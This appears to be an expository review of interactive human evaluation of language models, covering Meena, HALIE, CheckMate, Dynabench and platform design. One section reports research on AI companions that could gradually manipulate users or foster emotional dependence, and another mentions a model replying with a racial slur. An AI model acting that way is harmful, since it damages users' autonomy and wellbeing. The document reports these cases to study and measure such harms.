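# Interactive human evaluation of language models across domains

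## How interactive evaluation works and how its platforms are designed

Interactive evaluation tests a language model by having people hold conversations with it. Participants choose what to ask and when to stop, and researchers then measure what the participants thought of the model or what they achieved with its help. The more common method is static evaluation, in which researchers give the model a fixed set of inputs and score its outputs. Most benchmarks, the standard question sets developers use to compare models, are static. They are cheap to run, and a laboratory can give next year's model exactly the same test. But static tests don't record the questions that chatbot users write themselves, often badly, or what users decide to do with the replies.

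### One question tested both ways

A static test sends a model a question and compares its reply with an answer key, which the researchers fix independently of any participant. For example, the test might ask how many ways five people can sit around a round table, counting rotations of the same arrangement as one. A model that replies "24" is marked correct. The share of questions it answers correctly is its model-alone score.

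In an interactive test, a participant gets the problem and a chat window. She types "how many ways can I seat 5 people?" and forgets to mention that they are sitting around a table. The model answers 120, which is correct for a row of chairs. She might write down 120 and give the reply five stars, or she might remember the table, ask again and get 24. Even with the same model and problem, the result depends on what she types and on checkability, which is how easily she can tell during the study whether an answer is right.

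Researchers can keep the full record of this exchange, with any ratings attached to its steps, as an interaction trace. Her five stars are a first-person rating because she held the conversation herself. A score from someone who only reads the trace is a third-party rating. Whether she ended up with 24 is an outcome measure. Averaged over participants, it gives the joint score of people and model, which researchers can compare with the model-alone score and the person-alone score of people who worked without the model.

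### An early case: Google's Meena

Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, ran both static and interactive tests on Meena, a chatbot they built at Google to talk about any subject. For the static test, they collected 1,477 conversation openings of one to three turns, had each chatbot write the next line, and paid crowd workers to judge it. For the interactive test, crowd workers chatted with the bot about whatever they liked for 14 to 28 turns, counting both sides. Each model had 100 conversations, which gave at least 700 labelled replies per model.

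The workers labelled each reply as sensible or not and, if sensible, as specific or not. For example, "That's nice" is a sensible reply to "I love tennis" but not a specific one, since it would fit dozens of other remarks. A chatbot's score was the average of the percentage of its replies labelled sensible and the percentage labelled specific.

In free conversation, the full version of Meena scored 79%, an older chatbot called Cleverbot 56%, and Microsoft's DialoGPT 48%. Cleverbot and DialoGPT had ranked in the opposite order on the fixed openings, where DialoGPT scored 51% and Cleverbot 44%. Adiwardana and colleagues suggest two reasons. Cleverbot could steer a free conversation towards topics it handled well, which is arguably a real conversational skill. It also reliably handled greetings and goodbyes, which make up a good part of a short chat, but that advantage looks more like an accident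 of the format. In later work on programming, *When Benchmarks Talk* by Pan, Shar and colleagues also found that the order of ten models often changed greatly once the models had to get missing details from a simulated user, a second language model playing the participant.

Free conversation also revealed repetition that three-turn openings were unlikely to show. In about a third of the chats with an earlier version of Meena, the bot began to repeat itself towards the end. In one, it kept telling its partner that it would love to go to Japan.

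Conversations between two humans scored 86%, seven points above Meena, but some of that gap may come from differences in how the conversations were collected and labelled. The workers who chatted with Meena labelled its responses themselves, while separate workers labelled the human conversations afterwards, by majority vote. The volunteers in the human conversations also knew they were talking to a person, and people sometimes say odd things to a chatbot to test its limits.

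### Reliability and validity

An evaluation is reliable if repeating it, or changing the raters, gives the same result. Meena's average score in the interactive test was reliable, with a standard deviation of one percentage point over seven repeats. Individual judgements were much noisier. In the static test, workers agreed on whether a reply was sensible 76% of the time, and on whether it was specific 66% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.42 for sensibleness and 0.30 for specificity. Averaging over hundreds of labels cancels out this random disagreement, but not mistakes that all the raters share.

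Validity is whether a score reflects the quality it is meant to measure. In an invented example, two chatbots answer the same 100 factual questions. Chatbot A gets 60 right and always sounds sure of itself, while chatbot B gets 80 right and hedges. One group of raters gives A an average of 4.5 out of 5 and B 3.8, and a second group gives them 4.4 and 3.9. The ratings are reliable, because the order is the same and neither average moved by more than 0.1. But they are not a valid measure of accuracy, because A made twice as many mistakes and still scored higher. Adding a thousand raters would only make the wrong order look more certain. The bias in this example is real. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) cites work by Hosking and colleagues which found that assertive wording sways human feedback.

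Meena's developers also had a validity problem, because labelling replies only for whether they were sensible rewarded bland ones. They wrote a trivial program, GenericBot, that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Workers labelled 70% of its replies sensible, against 62% for DialoGPT. Adding a specificity label brought GenericBot's combined score down to 35%. The test still had no label for some qualities that people want from a chatbot, such as empathy and personality. XiaoIce, a Chinese chatbot designed for long-term engagement, scored 31%, although volunteers reported that it showed both.

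### What a platform designer has to decide

*Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (Smith, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) compares crowd workers, experts and a product's ordinary users as participants. Crowd workers are plentiful, and other laboratories can hire them too. Experts are hard to recruit, but they agree with one another more, so a study can detect smaller differences between models. People who choose to talk to a deployed chatbot are the most natural participants, but the product's needs may take priority over the research question, and outsiders will struggle to repeat the study.

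Rankings also depend on who takes part. Petrova and colleagues recruited 23,404 participants in Britain and the United States, balanced by age, ethnicity and politics, to compare 28 models. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.3 for ethnic groups and 1.5 for political ones. One model from the French company Mistral came second among Britons aged 18 to 34 and tenth among those aged 55 and over. Rankings from a platform open to anyone may therefore partly reflect the ages of its visitors.

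Designers must also decide whether participants choose their own topics or are given a set task. Participants who choose their own topics ask questions that no researcher would have thought of, but no two conversations are alike and there is usually no answer key. A set task makes scores comparable, but participants have no stake in the answer, and some will paste the question into the chat, which makes the evaluation little different from a static test.

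A related design choice is whether participants know the answer. Those who do can catch the model's errors, but they don't need its help and tend to ask the questions an examiner would. Participants who don't know the answer behave more like real users, but they may reward a confident mistake. A designer can get some of both benefits by withholding the answer key from participants and using it only to grade what they submit.

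Hiding the models' names, as Petrova and colleagues did, keeps a company's reputation from influencing the ratings. It also makes the evaluation less realistic, since people usually know which product they are using and this affects how much they trust it. Designers can hide other cues as well. *PRISM-X* (2026) describes PRISM, a set of conversations with 1,500 people in 75 countries. Participants moved a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect" without seeing the number behind it, so that earlier numbers would not anchor later ones.

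Raters can judge each reply or the whole conversation, and they can either give absolute scores or choose between two models. Smith and colleagues tried these combinations with crowd workers and chatbots of the time, in conversations where each side sent six messages, and no method was best in every case. Choosing between two replies at every turn worked well when one model's replies clearly fitted the conversation better. Comparing whole conversations worked better for differences that emerge only over several turns, such as the typical length of replies. Scoring one model at a time worked well when the models were similar but differed slightly in quality, such as two sizes of the same system.

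Psychologists have found that people give extra weight to the beginning and end of an experience, which affects any judgement of a whole conversation. Absolute scores vary between raters and drift from month to month. Comparisons don't need a fixed scale, which is one reason public voting sites such as Arena use them, but the number of possible pairs grows quickly, reaching 378 for 28 models. People also cannot always choose between two models. Participants in Petrova and colleagues' study declared a tie 10% of the time when naming an overall winner and 65% of the time on trust, ethics and safety. A short chat on a topic of the participant's choosing probably provides little evidence about those qualities.

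Conversations are also hard to compare because two models that reply differently invite different follow-ups. Petrova and colleagues sent every message to both models, so a follow-up might suit one model's last reply but not the other's. In PRISM, participants rated up to four models' replies to the opening message and then continued with only the best-rated model. This keeps the conversation natural but doesn't show how the other models would have handled the rest of it.

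Third-party ratings let researchers reuse old conversations and have many raters judge the same one. Finch, Finch and Choi (2022), in *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, had students hold 400 conversations with four chatbots and then gave the transcripts to outside evaluators. They concluded that yes-or-no labels on each reply, such as whether the bot contradicted itself, captured separate aspects of quality better than five-point scales or comparisons did. But outside raters may miss what the participant felt. Cho, Gowda and colleagues (2024), in *BOTEVAL*, describe a study in which chatbots moderated heated online discussions. Evaluators who played the moderated user gave the chatbots higher ratings for making the user cooperative and respectful than did evaluators who read the finished exchange as bystanders. It is not obvious which group to believe, since people are poor at judging changes in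 their own behaviour and bystanders have only the text.

All of these are opinions. Outcome measures, such as whether an answer was correct or how long a task took, don't depend on anyone's impression, but they require a task with a result that researchers can check, and they reveal little about whether the experience was pleasant or clear. They also need a baseline. If participants using a model get 70% of answers right, the model may have helped or hindered them, depending on whether similar people without it would have got 60% or 80%. Researchers can find out by randomly assigning some participants to a control group that doesn't use the model, but this requires more participants and a more artificial setting than ordinary use.

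### Reusable software

The moderation study used BotEval, open-source software that Cho and colleagues wrote so that researchers don't have to build a website for every experiment. Its screen has separate panes for the conversation, the instructions and a survey, which can stay hidden until the participant has exchanged a set number of messages. Administrators launch tasks, read conversations and pay or block workers from a dashboard. The chatbots run separately, and BotEval sends them messages over the internet. The researchers switched from first-person to third-party ratings by loading finished conversations, rewording the questions and setting the required number of messages to zero. CheckMate is a similar but more specialised platform, on which people work through mathematical problems with a chatbot and rate its replies.

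Newer tools lower the technical barrier further. *Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* (2025) presents a chat window that researchers can add to survey services such as Qualtrics. *Deliberate Lab* (Qian, 2025) describes a platform for live experiments with groups of people and models. In its first 12 months of public operation, 88 experimenters and 9,195 participants used the platform.

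*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) introduced a platform where participants try to write examples that a live model will get wrong and another person will get right. Participants see the model's answer at once and can try again. Other people then check the examples the model seems to have gotten wrong. The error rate is the number of confirmed model errors divided by the number of examples written. It was 33% for judging whether one sentence follows from another, 34% for answering questions about a passage, 35% for telling positive from negative text and 44% for detecting hate speech.

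These error rates were measured with people who were looking for errors, so they don't predict how often the models would fail in ordinary use. Kiela and colleagues acknowledge that the method can produce unnatural text and that it costs more. An earlier collection of this type cost about $1.00 per example, compared with $0.50 to $0.64 for ordinary ones. They also limited the first tasks to ones where the model gives a label or an extract from a passage, because it is hard to tell whether a model was fooled when it answers in free text. That restriction matters for chatbots, whose output is nearly all free text. *Dynatask* (2022) later let other researchers create their own tasks on the platform.

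### Harms that build up over repeated use

In *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems*, Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue for interactive evaluation on grounds of safety rather than model quality. Their example is a student who talks to an AI companion every day for months. Each reply would pass a standard safety test, yet the conversations could gradually shape the student's decisions and make the student emotionally dependent.

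Ibrahim and colleagues give several reasons why a static test would not detect this. Small effects can compound, as when slightly biased advice over many sessions changes how a manager hires. Attachment forms over a relationship rather than in one reply. Some behaviour, such as a model expressing humanlike desires, sometimes appears only after a few turns. Static tests also tend to be designed for one universal user, though people differ in expertise and state of mind and models adapt to them. And the tests have weak construct validity, meaning they don't measure what they are supposed to measure. A rater can establish that a reply contains manipulative language, but not whether it manipulated anybody, because that depends on how it affected the reader.

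The last point seems the strongest, and it holds however long the conversation is. The points about time also apply to interactive tests. Meena's test was interactive, but a single chat of 28 turns would also have missed the student's dependence. Detecting effects that develop over time requires measuring the same people repeatedly, which is rare and expensive. It also raises an ethical problem, which Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge, because researchers can't set out to make participants dependent. Records of real use avoid this problem, but companies seldom share them, and it is hard to separate cause from correlation in them. Simulated users put nobody at risk, but researchers need to check how closely they resemble real people. A less expensive approach is to establish in a human experiment that a certain pattern of language has a certain effect, then look for that pattern with a static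 test.

### A wider definition

Some researchers now use the term "interactive evaluation" for tests with no human participants. In *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science*, Xuan, Song and colleagues (2026) treat any evaluation as a procedure that turns admissible evidence into judgements. They call an evaluation interactive if its evidence includes trajectories from "consequential interaction" and the procedure turns those trajectories into judgements about the whole system's performance. A trajectory is a record of an interaction, which may include a program's actions and their results as well as messages. The interaction is consequential if what the system encounters next depends partly on what it did before, and if that dependence matters to the judgement.

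The condition excludes some tests that look interactive. A dialogue whose later prompts are fixed in advance does not count, however many turns it has, and neither do Meena's three-turn openings. A model's private reasoning doesn't count either, because nothing outside the model responds to it. A brief task with a software tool counts if the tool's output changes what happens next. Conversations with people are therefore one source of trajectories, alongside tools and digital environments, other AI agents, and mixtures of these.

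Xuan and colleagues sorted existing tests by the evidence they collect and the judgements they make, and found that most focused on task success. Few measured whether a system could recover from a mistake. Many of these tests record a whole trajectory but score only its end, which supports claims about completion but not about safety or efficiency. The same applies to a study of human conversations that keeps every message but reports one average rating.

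They also ask researchers to publish the protocol with the score, including the starting conditions, the permitted actions and the stopping rule. Meena's test illustrates why. If greetings and goodbyes did lift Cleverbot above DialoGPT, a longer minimum conversation might have reversed their order.

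## HALIE: five tasks tested with one framework

Meena's test covered a single activity, casual conversation. In *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction*, Lee, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) proposed HALIE (Human-AI Language-based Interaction Evaluation), a framework for many activities, and tried it on five: social dialogue, question answering, crosswords, summarization and metaphor writing. They concluded that the models that do best on benchmarks are not always the ones people work with best, though some of the evidence is thin.

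### How HALIE records an interaction

People use a language model through a system that includes a screen and software, which decides what text the model receives and how its replies appear. Researchers using HALIE describe this system as a series of states. A state is everything the system holds at one moment, mainly the text on the participant's screen. An action is anything the participant does, such as pressing a key, clicking "send" or answering a survey question. After every action, the software produces the next state. If the action requires the model, the software writes a prompt based on the current state, sends it to the model and displays the reply. The interaction trace lists the states and actions in order, as (s₁, a₁), (s₂, a₂) and so on, until an action ends the session.

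In HALIE's crossword system, the model received only the player's latest message, although the earlier ones stayed on the screen. Suppose a player working on the clue "Christmas in Chamonix" asks "what is the French word for Christmas?", gets the reply "Noël", and then asks "and for Easter?" The second question doesn't mention French, so the model might well answer badly. The player would probably blame the model for an error caused by the software. Because HALIE requires researchers to specify how the software builds each prompt, other researchers can spot such problems.

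The summarization system, by contrast, included in each prompt the articles the participant had already worked on and her corrected summaries, so that the model could learn from them.

### What HALIE measures

A typical benchmark scores the quality of a model's final output. HALIE adds three kinds of measurement. Researchers can measure the process, for example by counting a participant's queries or timing her. They can collect first-person ratings from the participant as well as third-party ones. They can also ask about preference, such as whether she enjoyed the session or feels that the finished text is hers. Preference and quality can differ, since a reader may dislike a story she admits is well written.

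Combining these choices gives eight kinds of measure, and a typical benchmark uses only one. A user's enjoyment of a crossword session, for instance, is a first-person measure of preference about the process. Lee and colleagues count automatic measures as third-party, which groups the share of correct quiz answers with a stranger's opinion of a summary. This hides an important difference, because the stranger's opinion may be biased in ways that an answer key is not.

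### The models and the tasks

Three of the four models came from OpenAI's GPT-3 family. Davinci was a large model trained only to continue text. TextDavinci also had instruction tuning (extra training to follow requests), and TextBabbage was a much smaller instruction-tuned model. The fourth model, Jumbo from AI21 Labs, had no instruction tuning, like Davinci. All participants were American crowd workers.

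For social dialogue, 189 people each chatted with a model about an everyday situation, such as losing their keys. They then marked which replies were sensible and specific, as Meena's testers had, and which ones put them off talking to the chatbot again. For question answering, 342 people took ten-question multiple-choice quizzes drawn from a pool of 30 questions in MMLU, a benchmark of exam-style questions. They had a model's help on half the questions. Another 350 people each spent about half an hour on one of five crosswords with a model in a chat window.

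The two writing tasks were smaller. In summarization, 39 people corrected model-written summaries of news articles, ten per session, and 18 other workers rated a sample of the uncorrected summaries. In metaphor writing, 32 people had ten minutes to write sentences that expressed a given metaphor, such as "That flat tire cost me an hour" for "time is money". They could press a button to get five suggestions from the model. Seven other workers rated the finished sentences.

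The table gives average scores on some of the measures. Lower is better for words edited and for minutes.

| Measure | TextDavinci | TextBabbage | Davinci | Jumbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue: replies marked specific | 83% | 81% | 92% | 84% |
| Dialogue: would talk to it again (out of 5) | 4.09 | 3.35 | 3.80 | 3.21 |
| Quiz: correct answers with the model | 69% | 52% | 48% | 54% |
| Crossword: correct letters | 63% | 47% | 55% | 56% |
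| Crossword: helpfulness (out of 5) | 3.14 | 2.27 | 1.92 | 2.20 |
| Summaries: words edited | 12.4 | 16.3 | 14.2 | 15.1 |
| Summaries: consistent with the article, third-party | 65% | 89% | 57% | 56% |
| Metaphors: minutes per sentence | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Metaphors: overall quality, third-party | 78% | 78% | 88% | 84% |

All four models are long out of date, so these numbers are useful for comparing measures but not for judging today's models. TextDavinci came first on most measures. In the quizzes, people using it outscored people working alone in all five subjects. A person with a model also usually outscored the model alone, except on US foreign policy, where both TextDavinci and Davinci were more accurate without a person.

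Some of TextDavinci's lead in the quizzes could come from differences between the people who used each model. Lee and colleagues checked this with a regression, found that accuracy differed between the groups given TextDavinci and Davinci, and warned that the groups may not have been equal to begin with. But the regression adds the same eight points for assistance whichever model people used, so it can't separate the effect of more capable participants from that of a more helpful model.

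### Where the measures disagreed

The quizzes compare static and interactive results most directly. On nutrition questions, TextBabbage had the lowest model-alone score of the four models, yet it tied with TextDavinci for the highest joint score. On US foreign policy, Davinci did best alone and Jumbo worst, but people did better with Jumbo than with Davinci. Lee and colleagues suggest that participants may have used the models to look up relevant facts instead of asking for the answer, and they acknowledge that such reversals were in the minority. The order of models can evidently change when people get involved, but the quizzes are too small to show how often, since each subject had only six questions and a single question could move a model-alone score by about 17 percentage points.

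In metaphor writing, the output and process measures also favored different models, though none of the differences was statistically significant. Participants edited the suggestions they accepted slightly less with TextDavinci (4.79 words) than with Davinci (4.83 words). But with Davinci they finished each sentence faster and asked for suggestions less often (0.77 times per sentence, compared with 0.92).

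In the crossword task, people's ratings of a model did not always match how well they did with it. Participants rated TextDavinci clearly more helpful than the other three models, but they filled in significantly more letters correctly with it on only one of the five puzzles. On another, taken from the *New York Times*, people did worse with both instruction-tuned models. TextBabbage's users rated it more fluent and easier to use than Davinci's and Jumbo's users rated theirs, but they got the fewest letters right. Lee and colleagues think fluent, confident mistakes may explain this. For example, when asked who won the 2018 World Cup, TextBabbage answered "The United States".

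That explanation is plausible, and people were misled even though crossword answers are fairly easy to check, since a wrong word often won't fit the grid. But with 350 people spread over four models and five puzzles, each combination had only about 18 players. The experiment also had no comparison group solving the crosswords without a model, so it can't show how much any of the models helped.

The summarization results are weaker evidence of a disagreement between first-person and third-party perspectives than Lee and colleagues suggest, because the two groups agreed about consistency. Outside raters judged 89% of TextBabbage's summaries consistent with the article, compared with 65% of TextDavinci's. Participants who rated the original summaries also put TextBabbage first, with 75% against TextDavinci's 56%. Yet they edited TextBabbage's summaries the most and TextDavinci's the least, and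 rated TextDavinci the most helpful. These findings are compatible because a consistent summary can still need a lot of rewriting. TextBabbage copied much longer stretches of the article than the other models did, which is a safe way to avoid contradicting it but doesn't necessarily make a good summary.

In the dialogue task, participants found TextDavinci's replies more sensible than Davinci's (94% against 89%) and more interesting (36% against 27%). But for both models, 91% of replies did not put participants off talking to the chatbot again. Lee and colleagues suspect that Davinci's replies made up for their faults by being more specific. When they gave both models the line "I have a cat" five times, every TextDavinci reply included a question about the cat's name. Davinci's replies were more varied, although one was "This sentence is false." The tie is only modest evidence that people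 prefer a lower-quality model, and participants rated TextDavinci slightly higher for the conversation as a whole.

### What the traces add to the scores

In a blog post for Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM, 2023), two of the researchers reexamined the quiz and crossword traces and found that a bad reply could still be useful. A static test would mark Jumbo's repetitive, incoherent text wrong, but that text led one player to the answer "strudel". The test would also mark instruction-tuned models wrong for fluently offering Kirschwasser, a cherry brandy, as a pastry.

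The traces also show that users adapted to their model. Users of Davinci and Jumbo learned to type the start of a sentence, such as "cancer is caused by", because those models were better at continuing text than at answering questions. Users of TextBabbage increasingly pasted in the answer choices. A short session may therefore underrate a model that users need time to learn.

Crossword players often typed short, clue-like prompts, which sometimes led the models to produce explicit or hateful text. When one player asked what a young pigeon is called, TextBabbage replied with a racial slur. The players were not trying to provoke the models, whereas safety testers often write prompts for that purpose.

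Some of the participants' confusion came from the wording of the MMLU questions, many of which begin with "As of" and a year. The CRFM post asks whether datasets written for static tests are suitable for people at all. Some errors may reflect a question's wording more than the quality of the model's help, which is a problem for validity.

### What a shared framework can compare

Lee and colleagues tested the same four models on all five tasks, so they could check whether an advantage in one task carried over to another. Instruction tuning helped a great deal in the quizzes but not obviously in metaphor writing, where Davinci did at least as well as TextDavinci. Instruction tuning may suit factual tasks better than creative ones, but differences in the prompts may also explain part of the pattern. In the quizzes and crosswords, the software sent the model only the participant's words, while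 in dialogue and metaphor writing it added worked examples, which usually help models without instruction tuning.

Scores from different tasks are even harder to compare. TextDavinci's helpfulness was 4.60 in the quizzes, 3.14 in the crosswords and 4.21 in metaphor writing, but the questions were different. Quiz takers compared having the model with not having it, while metaphor writers said whether it had given them new ideas. Query counts are also hard to compare, because Lee and colleagues treat fewer queries in the quizzes as a sign of efficiency, but more queries in the crosswords as a rough sign that people liked engaging with the model.

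Other interactive studies share this difficulty. In *Evaluating LLMs in Experiential Context*, Dierk, Healey and Dogan (2025) surveyed 23 recent papers on human-computer interaction and concluded that a model's performance in such studies is "often bespoke to the experiential context". HALIE works better as a checklist for designing a study than as a common scale. Lee and colleagues also designed it only for one person using one model, and they had to leave out models that replied too slowly for a live session, which a static test could have included.

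### What later work took over

HALIE took the idea of recording interaction traces from CoAuthor, an earlier platform for writing with a model, and extended it to tasks beyond writing. Mina Lee's thesis, *Designing and evaluating language models for human interaction*, describes both. CheckMate then used HALIE's categories in a study of mathematicians, and ChatBench compared the scores of models alone with the joint scores of people and models in a larger question-answering study.

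Lee and colleagues speculated that the gap between static and interactive performance had narrowed once developers began to train models for chat. Preference and measured performance can still differ. In *Scalable AI-based clinical communication training and automated assessment* (2026), 59 people practised clinical conversations with an animated avatar run by either GPT-4o-mini or a custom model called HAL. GPT-4o-mini seemed more natural to 54% of them and HAL to 22%. The participants' average communication scores, assigned by a language model, were nearly identical for the two models, at 0.437 and 0.438.

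Other researchers have reused HALIE's quiz results to test the simulated users in IQA-EVAL, a 2024 method. According to Wizwand's *Interactive Question Answering on IQA-EVAL MMLU-derived (TextBabbage)*, a page of collected results, simulated users based on GPT-3.5 and Claude scored 47% and 53% with TextBabbage's help, close to the 52% that people scored. One based on GPT-4 scored 83%, presumably because it could answer many of the questions without help. It also rated TextBabbage's helpfulness at 2.3 out of 5, while people rated it 3.84.

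*HAS-Bench* (2026) measures the process and the burden on the user as well as the outcome, but it too relies on simulated users. Human reviewers checked a sample of its scenarios for realism, but Lee and colleagues had argued that researchers should go further and run an evaluation with real people at least once, to find out which automatic measures agree with the human results.

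## CheckMate: mathematicians proving theorems with a chatbot

HALIE's crowd workers could check many of the models' answers fairly quickly. A mathematical proof is harder to check, because one wrong line can invalidate a page of convincing argument. In *Evaluating Language Models for Mathematics through Interactions*, Collins, Jiang and colleagues (2023) built the CheckMate platform to study how people work on proofs with a chatbot. Collins, Jiang and colleagues (2024) published a revised version under the same title in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The study describes in detail what mathematicians ask a chatbot, but its correctness scores come from participants who could not always recognize a false proof.

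### A session from start to finish

A participant picks one of six topics: linear algebra, number theory, probability theory, algebra, topology or group theory. She then sees a theorem to prove, such as that the ordinary average of some positive numbers is never smaller than their geometric mean. (For 2 and 8, the average is 5 and the geometric mean is √16, or 4.) Before chatting, she rates her confidence that she could prove the theorem alone, from 0 for "definitely could not" to 6 for "definitely can". The researchers can later use this rating to identify participants who were attempting theorems beyond their ability.

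The participant then talks to a model without knowing which one it is. The model receives only what she types, not the theorem on her screen, which some participants missed despite the instructions. The researchers don't suggest any questions because they wanted to see what people would ask unprompted. She can stop at any time, and there is a limit of 20 exchanges to guard against fatigue, though the longest conversation had only 12.

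Afterwards she goes back through the conversation and rates every reply on two scales, paraphrased here.

| Score | Correctness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Contains no mathematics | Actively harmful |
| 1 | Entirely wrong or meaningless | Very harmful |
| 2 | Several critical errors | Somewhat harmful |
| 3 | A critical error, or several small ones | Probably neither helps nor hurts |
| 4 | Mostly right, with at least one minor error | Somewhat helpful |
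| 5 | Nearly all right, with one or two minor errors | Very helpful |
| 6 | Fully correct | Definitely helpful |

Collins and colleagues used seven-point scales because some people avoid the ends of a scale. To avoid tiring participants, they asked only two questions per reply, one about quality and one about preference, following HALIE. Some of the wording is unclear. A reply with one minor error fits both 4 and 5 for correctness, and it isn't obvious that "actively harmful" is worse than "very harmful". A 3 also means a serious flaw on one scale but a neutral verdict on the other. A correctness score of 0 means "not applicable". It mostly went to replies to greetings and thanks, so the researchers left those replies out of nearly all their calculations.

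The participant then repeats the process with a second and a third model, in shuffled order. She gets a new theorem each time so that she doesn't carry what she learned from one model over to the next, but this means one model may get an easier theorem than another. Finally, she rereads all three conversations and ranks the models as mathematical assistants, with ties allowed.

### The study and its 25 entries

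Collins and colleagues ran the study in April 2023 with three OpenAI models: InstructGPT (which was not designed for chat), the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT, and GPT-4. They took 54 theorems, nine per topic, from ProofWiki, an online collection of proofs. The study produced a public dataset called MathConverse, with 25 entries and 261 exchanges, each a query and a reply.

The researchers recruited unpaid volunteers through a Cambridge mathematics mailing list, an online forum for people who write computer-checked proofs, and friends at other universities, so the participants were unusually interested in the subject. To protect privacy, the researchers stored no identifiers, so they can't rule out that someone took part twice. Participants tried about three theorems each, roughly one per model. Some complained that the site was slow, which may be why they didn't try more.

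Participants usually preferred the two chat models to InstructGPT. They ranked GPT-4 first most often and never last. But only 16 entries included a full comparison (15 by another count in the appendix), and five of the rankings contained ties. The order of the models is much less consistent in the average correctness ratings by topic.

| Topic | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 5.00 | 4.56 | 3.71 |
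| Group theory | 1.77 | 4.00 | 3.83 |
| Linear algebra | 3.11 | 5.29 | 5.65 |
| Number theory | 3.16 | 3.55 | 3.15 |
| Probability theory | 3.61 | 4.20 | 4.88 |
| Topology | 4.50 | 4.73 | 5.62 |

GPT-4 led in only three topics, and in algebra the models ranked in the reverse of the expected order. Each average covers only two to seven theorems, often different ones for different models, and Collins and colleagues rightly draw no conclusions from them. Determining which model is best at group theory would require a much larger study.

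### What people asked and when they stopped

In more than 90% of opening queries, participants asked for a definition, asked a general question about the mathematics, pasted in the whole theorem, or asked for help with one step. People who had rarely or never used AI were more likely to paste in the whole theorem, while experienced users more often broke the problem up. In later queries, participants also corrected the model, asked what a symbol meant, asked why the model had taken a step, or requested an example. One person asked for the intuition behind a proof and gave GPT-4's answer the top helpfulness score.

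Requests for definitions received some of the most helpful replies. When a participant pointed out an error, the model typically apologized and made another one, and this continued until the participant gave up. Collins and colleagues call these exchanges "frustration cycles".

People tended to stop either when the model had solved the problem (they rated its reply above 4 on both scales) or when it looked hopeless (below 2 on both). Ratings also fell as conversations went on, probably in part because participants who got a good answer early had already left, so the later exchanges came from harder cases.

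The number of exchanges is therefore a poor measure of quality on its own. Some participants also stopped for reasons that had little to do with needing help, and acted more as if they were testing the models. One reported about a month later having at first given each model three queries "to be fair". Another stopped after learning enough about what the model could do.

### The correlation between correctness and helpfulness

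Across all the exchanges, the two ratings had a Pearson correlation of 0.83, so a straight-line prediction from one would account for about 69% (0.83²) of the variation in the other. Collins and colleagues conclude that an assistant has to be largely correct to be useful in mathematics.

Some of that relationship is surely real, since a wrong proof is often a waste of time. But the same person gave both ratings on the same page, which could inflate the correlation. Someone who likes a reply may mark it up on both scales. Some participants may also be more generous than others on both, which would produce a correlation even if neither score depended on the reply. And a participant's mistakes about correctness will tend to agree with her view of helpfulness. If she believes a false proof, she might give it 6 for both correctness and helpfulness, which strengthens the correlation. An expert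 might have given the same proof 2 for correctness, which would weaken it.

A better test would have different people rate helpfulness and correctness, or use an answer key to judge correctness. Without such a test, the 0.83 correlation mainly shows how closely helpfulness is related to *perceived* correctness.

The correlation between correctness and helpfulness had some interesting exceptions. One participant rated a GPT-4 reply 2 for correctness and 4 for helpfulness. The reply was full of errors, but it had the outline of a valid proof and named the right theorem to use, the rank–nullity theorem, which relates the size of a linear map's output to the size of the set it sends to zero. In number theory, GPT-4 narrowly had the lowest average rating for correctness but the highest for helpfulness, though on only a handful of theorems.

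Participants also found some replies correct but of little use, giving them full marks for correctness but only 3 for helpfulness. When one person asked how to find a certain polynomial, GPT-4 responded with four paragraphs of general advice, beginning with determining its degree. Another asked what a "B-algebra" was and got a definition that was probably sound but didn't fit the problem, because ProofWiki uses the term in an unusual way. A third participant asked for a hint without success, then asked for a full solution. They found the solution helpful but noted that it would deprive a student of the chance to think. This drawback is hard to express on a scale that measures only whether a reply would help someone solve the problem.

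### When participants could not judge the mathematics

The study's most serious weakness is validity. Some participants who had reported a confidence of 3 or lower then rated false replies "completely correct". William Hart, a number theorist on the team, reviewed three examples. One reply got the degree of a polynomial wrong and then treated a polynomial of degree *n* as if it could be zero everywhere, which is impossible. Another relied on a claim about divisibility by 4 that held only when *n* was even. The third assumed that a matrix was equal to its transpose, the matrix flipped across its diagonal.

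An undergraduate could understand any of these errors once someone pointed it out, but they are harder to spot in a fluent page of algebra. One participant said they were "often too lazy" to check long proofs. The same person asked a model for a sharper estimate in a problem about approximating numbers by fractions, accepted its answer, and noticed that it was false only when rereading the conversation to rate it. Another compared the task to grading homework, which is easy when the work is all right or all wrong but hard when valid steps surround a mistake. A third looked facts up because they didn't want the study to depend on incorrect assertions. The correctness scores are therefore based on very different amounts of checking.

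How often this happened is unclear. The University of Cambridge news release *New open-source platform allows users to evaluate performance of AI-powered chatbots* reports that less confident participants were "more likely" to accept incorrect replies. That is plausible, but the paper describes instances and gives no rate. Only one person rated each reply, so there is no way to calculate how far two mathematicians would have agreed, and the reliability of the individual scores is unknown.

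Recruiting only experts would not be enough. Participants who already knew a proof had to imagine themselves as undergraduates meeting the theorem for the first time, so their helpfulness scores are guesses about what a student would find helpful. Collins and colleagues propose having students who have not solved the problems hold the conversations, while outside evaluators check the mathematics. This design seems sound, but it would still not record whether the student ended up with a valid proof, which CheckMate did not record either.

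### Two theorems that were false as written

After the study began, someone told the researchers that two of the 54 statements were wrong. They left both in to see whether anyone would notice.

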